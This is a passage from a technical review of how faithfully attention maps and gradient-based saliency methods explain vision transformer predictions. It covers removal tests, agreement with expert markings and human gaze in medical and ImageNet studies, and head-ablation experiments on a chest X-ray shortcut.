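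SaCo also has weaknesses. It uses the sizes of the saliences but only the order of the drops, so if the middle group in the example had lowered the confidence by 0.21 instead of 0.3, the score would still be 0.4. Squaring all three saliences would lower the score to 0.23, although the map would still rank the groups in the same order and a deletion test would give the same result. Because SaCo always leaves nine tenths of the image in place, removing an important group can have little effect if the same evidence appears elsewhere in the image.

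### What gradients and extra layers add

Wu, Kang and colleagues scored ten methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. Integrated gradients scored 0.165 and Grad-CAM 0.114. Four variants of attention maps show which additions help:

| | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.184 (raw attention) | 0.245 (rollout) |
| Attention with gradients | 0.378 | 0.456 |

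Adding gradients roughly doubled the score of last-layer attention and raised the score of attention from all layers by 86%. Using all layers instead of the last one raised the score by 34% without gradients and 20% with them. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention, which uses both gradients and all layers, was the best of the ten methods.

The scores depend on the number of groups. With five groups instead of ten, raw attention scored 0.320, rollout 0.337 and gradient-weighted attention 0.604. With twenty, they scored 0.141, 0.196 and 0.365. The three methods stayed in the same order, but a SaCo score is hard to interpret without knowing the number of groups.

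Grad-CAM did poorly here but was among the best methods in the breast MRI study, possibly because the name covers more than one method. Wu, Kang and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues in using a version that treats attention maps as the features, while Poolpol and colleagues describe versions that use the patch tokens.

### ImageNet and other image collections

In *Token Transformation Matters*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) removed pixels from the images in both orders, highest scores first and lowest scores first, and recorded DeiT's accuracy instead of its confidence. They didn't include a random map, but one should give the same area under the accuracy curve in both orders, so a difference of about zero can serve as the baseline. A more faithful map should give a larger difference.

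Their results, as differences in percentage points, are:

| Map | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.3 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Rollout | 10.9 | 22.0 | 16.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues) | 41.7 | 33.9 | 34.6 |

On ImageNet, accuracy averaged 25.4% when the pixels with the most attention were removed first and 48.7% when they were removed last. Raw attention was twice as good as rollout on ImageNet but half as good on the two CIFAR datasets. Which method is more faithful also depends on the model. On ViT-B, the predicted class's probability dropped more on average with rollout (0.688) than with raw attention (0.652), and ViT-L gave nearly the same figures.

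Wu, Duan and colleagues' method, TokenTM, starts from gradient-weighted attention and also accounts for how each layer changes the length and direction of each vector. This raised the difference on ImageNet only from 41.7 to 42.4, probably because the gradient of an attention weight already depends on the value vectors. Adding layers helped more. On ViT-B, TokenTM's score rose from 31.2 with the first nine layers to 39.2 with all twelve.

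In 2025, *There is More to Attention* also compared the two orders, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Random maps scored 0.02, and a map that always marks the centre of the image scored 1.26. A filtered form of rollout, which keeps only unusually high values in each head, scored 8.05, higher than ordinary rollout. AttnLRP scored highest, at 8.69. The filtered map scored far above the centre map, so it does more than mark where the subject usually appears.

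AttnLRP did much worse in the 2026 comparison by Buratti and colleagues, which also used 5,000 ImageNet images. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher scores are better. On ViT-Base with mean fill, AttnLRP scored 0.29, and their own method, GradSkip, scored 0.45. They didn't test raw attention or rollout. The method most similar to these was TAM, which traces attention through the layers as a chain of transitions and scored 0.27. Changing the fill to black or random values changed TAM's score by only 0.01, and GradSkip still scored highest.

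GradSkip's lead may be somewhat inflated because Buratti and colleagues chose its two main settings using the same measure on the ImageNet validation set, from which their test images also came. They say they tuned the competing methods too. Without its threshold for weak heads, GradSkip scored 0.37, below two of its competitors.

Buratti and colleagues also tested whether heads with concentrated attention give more faithful maps. Compared with using all the heads, using only the most concentrated quarter, as measured by entropy, raised the score by 0.25 on average, while using the least concentrated quarter lowered it slightly. This is better evidence than most for using entropy to choose heads, because the test removes parts of the image. But the spread in scores was as large as the average gain, and the test used GradSkip's maps, which depend on gradients as well as attention.

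Ali and colleagues used a different test, faithfulness correlation, on five smaller image collections, including flowers, dogs and indoor scenes. It removes random sets of features and checks whether sets with higher total scores in the map cause larger changes in the output. A perfect result is 1. Rollout scored between 0 and 0.046, Grad-CAM between 0 and 0.029, and LRP between 0.006 and 0.032. Of these three, rollout scored highest on three collections and LRP on the other two. FocusViT, Ali and colleagues' own method, scored higher than all three on every collection but exceeded 0.07 on only one, where it scored 0.156. Because the scores are so close to zero, the ranking is weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

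### Comparing areas from different models

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* reports an unusually good result for rollout. The audit trained four kinds of network to sort wafer maps (small images that show which chips on a silicon disc are faulty) into nine classes. With black fill, rollout on ViT-Tiny had a deletion area of 0.211. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on the other three networks: two convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer that processes the image at several resolutions.

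The audit's explanation is that a method works better when it is based on the operations the model uses to pass on information. For ViT-Tiny, these are the attention weights. However, the audit compares four model-method pairs, and deletion area depends on both the model and the method.

The models may differ in their confidence before any patches are removed and in how strongly the fill affects them. In the test by Naseer and colleagues, removing a random half of the patches left DeiT-S largely intact but made ResNet-50 useless, so even a random map would get a much better deletion area on ResNet-50. The maps also differ in resolution. ViT-Tiny divides a wafer map into 256 patches, while the last feature map of Swin-Tiny has only 2 × 2 cells, so Grad-CAM has four values to rank the whole image.

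The audit included a partial control for this, using RISE. RISE covers random parts of an image many times and scores each location by the model's confidence when that location is visible, so it works the same way on any network. With RISE maps, the deletion area was about 0.1 for all four networks. All four can therefore lose confidence quickly if removal starts with the right regions, so the gap between 0.211 and the other scores must come largely from the maps. The result also shows that rollout was far from the best possible map for ViT-Tiny. However, RISE has an advantage in this test because it builds its maps from masked images and the test also masks images.

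The ranking of the networks reversed when patches were blurred instead of filled with black. Black isn't neutral in these pictures because it represents the background outside the disc, and blurring can leave traces of a defect visible. The audit concludes that faithfulness scores depend on the combination of model, method and way of removing patches, and doesn't claim a universal ranking. To compare maps across models, one would at least want each model's score for a random removal order, with the same fill and grid.

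### Where the tests agree

Attention maps contain some information about which patches affect the output. In the breast MRI study, ranking patches by last-layer attention or rollout worked better than ranking them at random. Both methods also had positive SaCo scores on ImageNet, and both gave lower accuracy on all three of Wu, Duan and colleagues' datasets when the highest-scoring patches were removed first.

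Weighting attention by class gradients can make the map considerably more faithful. Gradient rollout did this for the MRI scans, as did the method of Chefer and colleagues under SaCo and on all three collections. The gain isn't guaranteed, as Grad-SAM and GMAR show. It may also come partly from the class information in the gradients, but that is a good reason to use them for explaining a particular prediction.

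The tests give conflicting results on whether rollout is better than last-layer attention, and on which method is best overall. They are also better evidence about methods than about single maps. In *There is More to Attention*, the deletion area for photographs of Mexican buildings was 0.345 with rollout and 0.315 with AttnLRP, but the spread between images was about 0.18 for each method. To check whether the map of one scan can be trusted, a user would have to remove patches from that scan.

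## Agreement with experts' markings and human gaze

Many researchers compare a map with the region that people consider relevant, such as a doctor's box around a tumour or the places where viewers look. This comparison tests whether the map is plausible, not whether the model relies on the marked region. In the few studies that measured both, the methods with more plausible maps were usually also better at showing what the model relies on, with some important exceptions.

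### The pointing game and overlap

The pointing game uses only the brightest point of a map. Its score is the share of images in which that point lies inside the marked region.

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), uses a larger part of the map. For a highlighted region M and a marked region B, it is

IoU = area of (M ∩ B) / area of (M ∪ B)

The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

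A heatmap has no edge, so researchers must choose where the highlighted region ends. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) keeps the brightest 5% of pixels, about 10 of 196 patches, and draws the smallest rectangle around them. This makes the score sensitive to stray bright spots. Suppose an expert's box covers 4 × 4 patches and the map's nine brightest patches form a 3 × 3 block inside it. The overlap is 9/16, or 0.56. If a tenth bright patch lies in a far corner of the image, the rectangle might stretch to 8 × 8 patches, and the overlap would fall to 9/71, or 0.13, although the pointing game would still count a hit.

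Both scores also depend on the size of the marked region. If a box covers 60% of the image, a random point lands inside it 60% of the time. The overlap between a tumour that fills one patch and a ten-patch rectangle can't exceed 0.1.

### DINO's object outlines

Much of the trust in attention maps comes from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO. DINO trains a network to match the output of a second copy of itself when the two see different crops of the same image. The second copy is a running average of the network's earlier versions. Training uses no labels, yet the CLS token's last-layer attention often follows the outline of an object.

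To measure this, Caron and colleagues kept the patches that held most of the attention (60% according to the main text, 80% according to the appendix) and compared them with object outlines in PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs. The table lists the overlap scores, out of 100, beside the ImageNet accuracies they report for the same small architecture. DINO, MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL all learn without labels, and their accuracies come from a linear classifier added afterwards.

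| Training of ViT-S/16 | Overlap with outlines | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | – |
| With labels | 27.3 | 79.8% |
| DINO | 45.9 | 77.0% |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 | 72.7% |
| SwAV | 46.8 | 73.5% |
| BYOL | 47.8 | 71.4% |

The model trained with labels classified best, but its attention outlined objects only slightly better than an untrained network's. BYOL's attention outlined objects best, but its accuracy was the lowest. Good outlines are therefore neither necessary for accurate classification nor a sign of it.

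Low overlap also doesn't mean a classifier ignores the object. If a dog's head is enough to identify the breed, a model could attend to the head alone and score poorly against an outline of the whole dog. DINO's maps exist before anyone adds a classifier, so they can't show what that classifier will use.

### Expert boxes in four medical datasets

Chung and colleagues tested whether attention maps are as convincing on medical images. They used labelled images to train ViT-B/16 on four two-class tasks: finding polyps in images of the colon (CP-Child), tumours in breast MRI (DUKE), inflammation of the oesophagus (Kvasir), and fractures, implants and other abnormalities in bone X-rays (MURA). For each task, they trained four models, starting from random weights, ImageNet training with labels, DINO and MAE, which gave 16 models in total. Medical experts drew a box around the diseased region in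 50 images per dataset.

The study compared last-layer CLS attention, Grad-CAM on the last attention layer, and the method from "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization", which combines relevance scores with class gradients and is labeled "relevance" in the table.

| Dataset and starting weights | Accuracy | Hit rate: Grad-CAM | Hit rate: attention | Hit rate: relevance | IoU: Grad-CAM | IoU: attention | IoU: relevance |
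|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, random | 96.0% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Polyps, labels | 99.7% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Polyps, DINO | 99.6% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Polyps, MAE | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Breast MRI, random | 74.6% | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Breast MRI, labels | 78.9% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
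| Breast MRI, DINO | 78.5% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Breast MRI, MAE | 79.8% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oesophagus, random | 69.3% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Oesophagus, labels | 85.3% | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Oesophagus, DINO | 85.0% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Oesophagus, MAE | 85.5% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
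| Bone X-rays, random | 70.2% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bone X-rays, labels | 80.6% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Bone X-rays, DINO | 81.0% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Bone X-rays, MAE | 82.2% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Attention beat Grad-CAM in 14 of 16 comparisons by hit rate in the pointing game and in 15 by overlap. Against the relevance method, attention had the higher hit rate ten times, tied twice and lost four times. Three of those ten wins were by only one or two images, each of which changes the hit rate by 0.02. By overlap, the relevance method beat attention 13 times, including in all 12 comparisons with pretrained weights. Stray bright patches in the attention maps may explain part of the difference between the two measures, because they stretch the rectangle used to calculate overlap without moving the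 brightest point.

Box size affects the scores. The weakest oesophagus model, with 69.3% accuracy, had the highest attention hit rate in the table, 0.98. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes for the oesophagus and the bone X-rays often fill much of the image and inflate the scores, and they recommend exact outlines for future work. They don't report how often a random or central point would fall inside the box. On breast MRI, no method's overlap exceeded 0.08, probably because the tumours are small, although DINO's attention peak was inside the box in about half of the images.

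DINO's attention had the highest hit rate only on breast MRI, so its advantage on photographs doesn't carry over reliably.

Chung and colleagues suggest using attention maps to find the most important location in an image and the relevance method for other purposes. The pointing game supports this advice only if "important" means important to a doctor.

### The polyp classifiers

The polyp model trained from random weights had an attention hit rate of 0.96, while the one pretrained with labels had a hit rate of only 0.36. Yet the pretrained model classified images more accurately, at 99.7% compared with 96.0%. These accuracies understate the difference in detecting polyps because 1,100 of the 1,400 validation images had none. Based on the published recall, the model trained from random weights missed 34 of the 300 images with polyps, and the pretrained model missed one.

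The better model may have learned another strategy, such as using the tissue around the polyp or some trace of how doctors photograph polyps. It might also collect information about the polyp in earlier layers, so that it can classify the image without its last-layer attention peaking on the polyp. The relevance maps offer little evidence that it relies less on the polyp, since their hit rate was 0.54 for both models and their overlap was higher for the better one (0.55 against 0.33).

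An attention sink could also have moved the peak. The two models' attention maps had nearly the same overlap (0.42 and 0.45), which would make sense if the brightest patch had moved while the rest of the map stayed near the polyp. But a sink far from the polyp should have stretched the rectangle and lowered the overlap. The models pretrained with labels also had high hit rates on the bone X-rays and the oesophagus, though the large boxes there make hits easy. Nobody measured the norms of the brightest tokens, which would have been a simple check.

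Fifty images are enough to show that these two models differ, though too few to detect small differences. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 87% to 99% for the model with 48 hits and 24% to 50% for the model with 18. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs. The study reports one model per starting point, and a second run might have produced a model with its attention peak somewhere else.

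High hit rates are just as hard to interpret. If the 50 images are typical of the 300, the weaker model classified about six of the 50 as free of polyps. Its attention peak fell outside the box in only two. So in several images that the model classified as free of polyps, the peak was probably on a polyp.

The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Chung and colleagues didn't rerun the models with the polyps or attention peaks covered. They caution that expert markings can mislead when a model relies on spurious correlations.

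### A chest tube instead of the disease

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) compared saliency maps with experts' markings and also removed image patches. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often drain the air through a tube, so a tube on an X-ray suggests the diagnosis even though it isn't part of the disease.

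They trained a vision transformer on four public X-ray collections and compared Grad-CAM with the gradient-weighted attention of Chefer and colleagues. When they removed patches, they replaced them with patches from an image that the model classified as having no pneumothorax. To measure plausibility, they used the effective heat ratio, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the expert's marking, combined over many cutoffs. The results below are for SIIM-ACR, a collection with exact outlines of the pneumothorax.

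| Measure | Gradient-weighted attention | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, highest scores removed first (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Average confidence, lowest scores removed first (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Effective heat ratio (higher is better) | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Gradient-weighted attention also did better in all three comparisons on two other collections, so here the more faithful method was also the more plausible one. But a ratio of 0.16 means most of the highlighted area was outside the pneumothorax.

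On some X-rays, the maps from both methods highlighted the chest tube instead of the disease. If the model was using the tube, those maps correctly showed what it used but scored worse on the heat ratio as a result. Wollek and colleagues conclude from looking at the maps that their models had a strong bias towards tubes. They didn't erase the tubes to confirm this, but the removal results make it credible, and earlier research had found the same problem in other classifiers.

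Three radiologists then rated the maps. They found gradient-weighted attention useful in 47% of cases and Grad-CAM in 39%. The two methods were nearly equal when the model had correctly found a pneumothorax (47 and 46 useful ratings out of 90), but gradient-weighted attention did better when the model was wrong (41 and 27 out of 90). A useful map is more valuable when the model is wrong than when it is right. After the study, the radiologists said the maps had helped them notice the model's focus on tubes.

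The maps had a small effect on diagnosis. With gradient-weighted attention, the radiologists recognised 86 of 135 cases of pneumothorax instead of 83, and with Grad-CAM they didn't improve. Even artificial maps made from the true outlines were rated "useful" in only 19 of the 30 cases where the model was right.

### Medical comparisons without expert markings

Two other medical studies measured faithfulness but judged plausibility only by eye. In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) trained a ViT-Base model to classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy, with 95.4% accuracy. They computed faithfulness correlation, which Ali and colleagues also used, on 300 test images.

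The relevance method that Chung and colleagues later used scored 0.16 on average, attention rollout scored 0.10, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image, scored 0.07. Scores varied widely between images, with spreads of 0.18, 0.08 and 0.13 respectively. The relevance maps also looked the most accurate to the researchers, and the rollout maps looked the least accurate.

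The result for rollout may not indicate any faithfulness. Komorowski and colleagues used the absolute value of each correlation for rollout, because its maps don't belong to a particular class, and kept the signs for the other two methods. If rollout's correlations were noise around zero with a spread of 0.125, their absolute values would have an average of 0.10 and a spread of 0.08, which matches what they found.

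Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient rollout on microscope images of blood cells and on breast ultrasound, using ViT, DeiT, DINO and Swin models. They judged by eye that Grad-CAM gave focused maps and gradient rollout gave scattered ones that often highlighted the background. They write that Grad-CAM also did better on the removal tests throughout, but their tables show a more mixed result. On both datasets, Grad-CAM had the better deletion area for DeiT and DINO, and gradient rollout had the better one for ViT and Swin. For ViT on blood cells, gradient rollout was clearly better, with an area of 0.42 compared with 0.60 for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

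DINO with Grad-CAM looked best and had the best deletion and insertion areas on both datasets. Barekatain and Glocker take this as a reason to prefer DINO where explanations matter, even though ViT and Swin were more accurate. However, areas from different models aren't directly comparable, and these models also differed in size.

Grad-CAM did poorly in medical studies by Chung and colleagues and by Wollek and colleagues, but it tied for first in the breast MRI tests by Poolpol and colleagues.

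### Filtered attention and human gaze

Gaze data record where people look, without asking them to draw a box. *There is More to Attention* uses gaze to test a filtered form of rollout. The method multiplies attention matrices across layers, as ordinary rollout does, but separately for each head. It then sets each value in a head's map to 1 if it is at least μ + Kσ and to 0 otherwise, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map's values. The final map is the sum of the filtered maps, each weighted by its head's largest value before filtering. A class-specific version first multiplies the attention weights by class gradients.

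The filter keeps rare, high values on the assumption that they are informative. Attention sinks also produce such values, so the filter could keep those too. On photographs of Mexican buildings, K between 0.5 and 1 generally worked best.

The gaze data for these photographs cover 284 images. The viewers had to identify the architectural style, as the classifier does, so the comparison is fairer than one with free viewing. The table gives each map's correlation with the gaze map, its AUC for picking out the 5% of pixels with the most gaze (0.5 is chance), and its deletion area.

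| Map | Correlation with gaze | AUC for gaze | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered rollout, class-specific | 0.489 | 0.807 | 0.282 |
| Rollout with class gradients (SAW) | 0.458 | 0.788 | 0.296 |
| Filtered rollout | 0.450 | 0.773 | 0.323 |
| Relevance with class gradients | 0.447 | 0.752 | 0.325 |
| Rollout | 0.410 | 0.702 | 0.345 |
| AttnLRP | 0.417 | 0.615 | 0.315 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.388 | 0.573 | 0.414 |

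The six methods other than AttnLRP rank in the same order in all three columns. AttnLRP was third by deletion area but second to last by AUC for gaze. It nearly matched the best method (0.90 against 0.92) in the test that compares removing the highest scores first with removing the lowest first, but it did badly in the insertion test, with an area of 0.552 when every other method scored at least 0.82. Differences between neighbouring rows are small compared with the spread between images, which is about 0.16 for the correlations.

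AttnLRP's poor match with gaze may be due more to the texture of its maps than to the locations they highlight. AttnLRP scores each token separately, which gives its maps a checkerboard pattern, whereas gaze maps are smooth. Blurring the AttnLRP maps before the comparison would have tested this.

The second collection, SALICON, has 1,000 images of busier scenes and records mouse pointing as a substitute for gaze. On these images, AttnLRP had one of the highest correlations (0.673, against 0.676 for class-specific filtered rollout and 0.550 for rollout), but its AUC was 0.494, no better than chance. Whether the same maps count as plausible can therefore depend on the measure.

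People also tend to look at the middle of a picture. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a map favouring the centre predicts gaze well, although the models it tested predicted some fixations that the centre map missed. *There is More to Attention* includes a centre map in its removal tests but not in its gaze comparison, so it is unclear how much of the agreement it reports comes from subjects being in the centre of the image. According to *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a vision transformer's agreement with human fixations also seems to vary considerably between heads, layers and training methods.

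### Where plausible and faithful rankings part

Methods that add class gradients do better than raw attention both on overlap with experts' boxes and in removal tests on ImageNet, at least for pretrained models. In the pointing game, however, raw attention usually won or tied. The pointing game uses only the brightest point in a map, while removal tests depend on the order of all the patches.

Such agreement is expected when a classifier mostly uses the object or the disease itself, but not when it relies on something else, as with the chest tubes. *There is More to Attention* argues that plausibility should take priority over other criteria because people read the maps. That would be the wrong priority for someone checking a classifier for shortcuts such as the tube.

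## Switching off the heads that the statistics single out

A classifier may make little use of what a head passes on, even when the head attends to something suspicious, such as stamped text on an X-ray. One way to check is to switch the head off and see whether the predictions change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did this with the head that had by far the most concentrated attention in ViT-Base/16, and few predictions changed. They think this is because other heads carry the same information, but their results fit several other explanations equally well.

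### What it means to switch off a head

Switching off a head, also called head ablation, means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the image while the rest of the model runs as usual. The simplest replacement is zero. Setting all of the head's attention weights to zero after the softmax has the same effect, because the head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by those weights.

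Setting a head's output to zero can change the model's predictions even when the head carries almost no information about the image. Suppose a head adds about 5 to one number in the CLS vector for every image, and the exact amount varies by only 0.2. The head then passes on very little about the image, but zeroing its output lowers that number by about 5, to a value that the later layers did not receive during training.

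Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many images. In this example, that would change the number by about 0.2 at most. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) points out that this only reduces the problem, because the average may still be wrong for an unusual image.

Activation patching instead replaces an internal vector with one from another run of the model. The researcher runs the model on one image, such as an X-ray with stamped text, and saves the internal vectors. The researcher then runs it on a second image that differs in one respect, such as the same X-ray without the text, and replaces one vector with its saved counterpart before the later layers run. If the output moves towards the output for the first image, the later layers use something in that vector that differs between the two images. Patching is more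 specific than ablation because it leaves whatever the two images have in common in place.

### Why the predictions may stay the same

If switching off a head changes nothing, the model may not use what the head passes on, or other heads may supply the same information. Suppose a classifier has two classes, "healthy" has a score of 2, and "pneumonia" starts at 0 but gets 3 from each of two heads. Switching off either head leaves "pneumonia" ahead by 3 to 2, so the classification stays the same even though both heads contribute to the score.

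| Heads switched off | Score for "pneumonia" | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.98 |
| One | 3 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0 | 0.12 |

Switching off one head at a time doesn't change the predicted class, which remains "pneumonia", but it does change the probabilities, so it is better to record those than to count changed predictions. Even the probabilities can fail to show the effect if a later head makes up for the loss. Kadem and Zheng mention backup heads, which become active only when another head is off.

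One remedy is to switch off many heads together. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) concludes from single-head tests that information from the picture is spread over many heads. It therefore estimates each head's contribution from runs with 75% of the heads switched off.

The sample may also be too small. If switching off a head changes 5% of predictions, a test on 200 images gives ten changed predictions, which is too few to tell whether the changes are concentrated in one kind of image.

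### The head that favours the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi ran a ViT-Base/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, on 200 chest X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. They sorted all 144 heads by entropy, attention distance and largest weight on a single patch. In the first six layers, the average entropy was between 5.0 and 5.2 nats, close to the maximum of 5.28. Only three of the 144 heads had an entropy below 3 nats.

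| Head | Entropy (nats) | Largest weight on one patch | Mean attention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 (layer 8, head 10) | 2.88 | 0.346 | 6.18 |
| L9H3 | 2.91 | 0.090 | 2.28 |
| L7H2 | 2.97 | 0.094 | 2.00 |

The three entropies are nearly equal, but L8H10's peak is almost four times as high as the other two. The next-highest peak in the model is 0.124.

The low entropy of L7H2 and L9H3 could partly reflect the CLS token's attention to itself rather than focused attention to the image. The published formula sums over the 196 patches and shows no rescaling of their weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, a head that put half its weight on the CLS token and spread the rest evenly over the image would have an entropy of 2.99.

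To measure how often L8H10 favours the corner, Muhumuza and Kalenzi compared the average attention on the nine patches in the top-left corner with the average on the central 6 × 6 patches, roughly where the lungs are. In 123 of the 200 images, the corner average was more than twice the central one. The ratio averaged 57.5 in these affected images and 0.77 in the other 77. They report that the difference is highly significant, but they had used the same ratio to divide the images, so a significant result was almost guaranteed.

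The ratio is so large partly because the centre received so little attention. In the affected images, the nine corner patches received an average of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the head's attention in total, compared with 4.6% if attention were spread evenly. The peak of 0.346 comes from the patch with the text in the first X-ray examined. That patch alone would bring the corner average to 0.038, more than twice the actual average, so that X-ray isn't typical. L8H10 does give the corner more than an even share of its attention, but in most images the larger part goes elsewhere.

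The same pattern appeared in 79% of 200 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. Muhumuza and Kalenzi also found a corner-favouring head in DeiT-Base (88% of images) and another in ViT-Large/16 (80%). These replications are good evidence that such heads are common, but they measure only attention, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not switch off the heads in those two models.

### What happens when the text disappears

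Muhumuza and Kalenzi next changed the images to see what draws the head's attention. When they replaced the corner with a flat grey square, attention to the lungs rose from 0.0026 to 0.0202 per patch, but attention to the corner rose too. They attribute the corner's increase to the square's sharp contrast with its surroundings.

They then painted out the text using a program that fills gaps with texture from the surrounding image. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the affected images and stayed about the same in the others (0.99).

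So the contents of the corner influence where L8H10 attends. It is less certain that the text is responsible, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi selected the affected images for their unusually high corner attention, and almost any change to the corner might have lowered it. Painting over an equally large area without text would have been a useful control. Text should add both local contrast and edges, but the affected images had only more contrast in the corner, not significantly more edges (p = 0.622).

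The painting-out experiment shows that something in the corner affects the head's attention. It did not measure predictions, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the diagnosis.

### Switching off one head and then three

Muhumuza and Kalenzi used two classifiers that other people had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. One has five classes and was trained on a collection called CheXpert, and the other only detects pneumonia. They switched off L8H10 in each and ran the same 200 images. In the five-class model, they also tried switching off L7H2, L8H10 and L9H3 together.

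| Classifier and heads switched off | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Pneumonia, L8H10 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Five classes, all three heads | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups don't really differ. None of the three values suggests that the affected images depend more on these heads. (With all three off, the percentages correspond to 12 and 9 images, or 10.5% of the total, though the paper gives 10.0%.)

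But the percentages also don't show that the groups are equal. With L8H10 off, six predictions changed among the affected images and four among the others. By a rough calculation, the true rate of changed predictions in the affected images could be from 7 percentage points lower to 6 points higher than in the others. With three heads off, the range is about 11 points lower to 7 points higher. An effect large enough to matter in a hospital could easily go unnoticed in a sample of this size.

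We can't tell whether a 5% change is large for one head, because Muhumuza and Kalenzi didn't switch off any other heads for comparison. The increase to 10% with three heads may mean only that removing more of the model disturbs it more. Switching off three randomly chosen heads could have had the same effect.

It is also unclear whether L8H10 still attends to the corner in the two fine-tuned classifiers. Muhumuza and Kalenzi identified the head in the ImageNet model, and fine-tuning can change what a head does. To check, they fine-tuned the original model on 200 images. After they updated all 12 layers, 121 of the 123 affected images were still affected. This makes it plausible that the head still attends to the corner in the two classifiers, but the CheXpert classifier was trained on far more data.

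Their other fine-tuning test provides no evidence about this because it updated only the last two layers. Attention in layer 8 depends only on the layers up to that point, so the head's behaviour should have stayed exactly the same. The one image that changed group must have done so for another reason, such as a small difference in how the software processed it.

They also suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, because the share of affected images rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. That increase is two images, and the average corner-to-centre ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2 at the same time.

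### Is the shortcut hidden?

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components of the model carry the text signal, so switching off a few of them has no specific effect. They describe the signal as "completely invisible to output-level evaluation", that is, to any test based only on the model's predictions. If they are right, a hospital could test a classifier thoroughly and still miss a dangerous shortcut.

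Duplication is a reasonable hypothesis, since any of ViT-Base/16's 143 other heads might also respond to the corner, but the three-head test supports it only weakly. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call L7H2 and L9H3 carriers of the text signal, although they picked these heads for low entropy and report no corner-to-centre ratio for either. If they measured the CLS token's attention distance from the centre of the image, as their description suggests, distances of 2.00 and 2.28 mean that both heads attend mostly to the middle of the X-ray.

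They argue that the three-head result rules out the possibility that the classifier ignores the text. However, if the classifier did ignore it, switching off the heads that attend to it would also affect both groups of images about equally. The duplication hypothesis is hard to refute by switching off heads, because one can explain any null result by supposing that more heads carry the signal.

These classifiers might ignore the text because they learned from other collections of X-rays, where stamped text may look different or be unrelated to the diagnosis. A classifier that learned to recognise one hospital's stamp wouldn't necessarily respond to another's.

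The corner may also serve as an attention sink for L8H10. Corners of X-rays often contain plain dark background next to the text, and the nine-patch average doesn't separate the two. The flat grey square also attracted attention, and the affected images had darker corners on average. The peak on the text in the first X-ray fits this explanation less well. Measuring the norms and value vectors of the corner tokens would help test this explanation.

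### The missing test

The most useful experiment would be to run the fine-tuned classifier on the images before and after painting out the text, and record all the class probabilities. Muhumuza and Kalenzi already had the altered images, so this would have taken only 200 extra runs per classifier, plus some with a different area painted out as a control.

If the probabilities barely change, the classifier doesn't use the text in these images, and there is no hidden shortcut to explain. If they change more than in the control, the classifier uses the text, however many heads carry it, because painting out the text removes the signal for all of them at once. This is also a test of the output, so at least one output test would detect the shortcut. Zech and colleagues detected a similar shortcut by measuring accuracy at another hospital.

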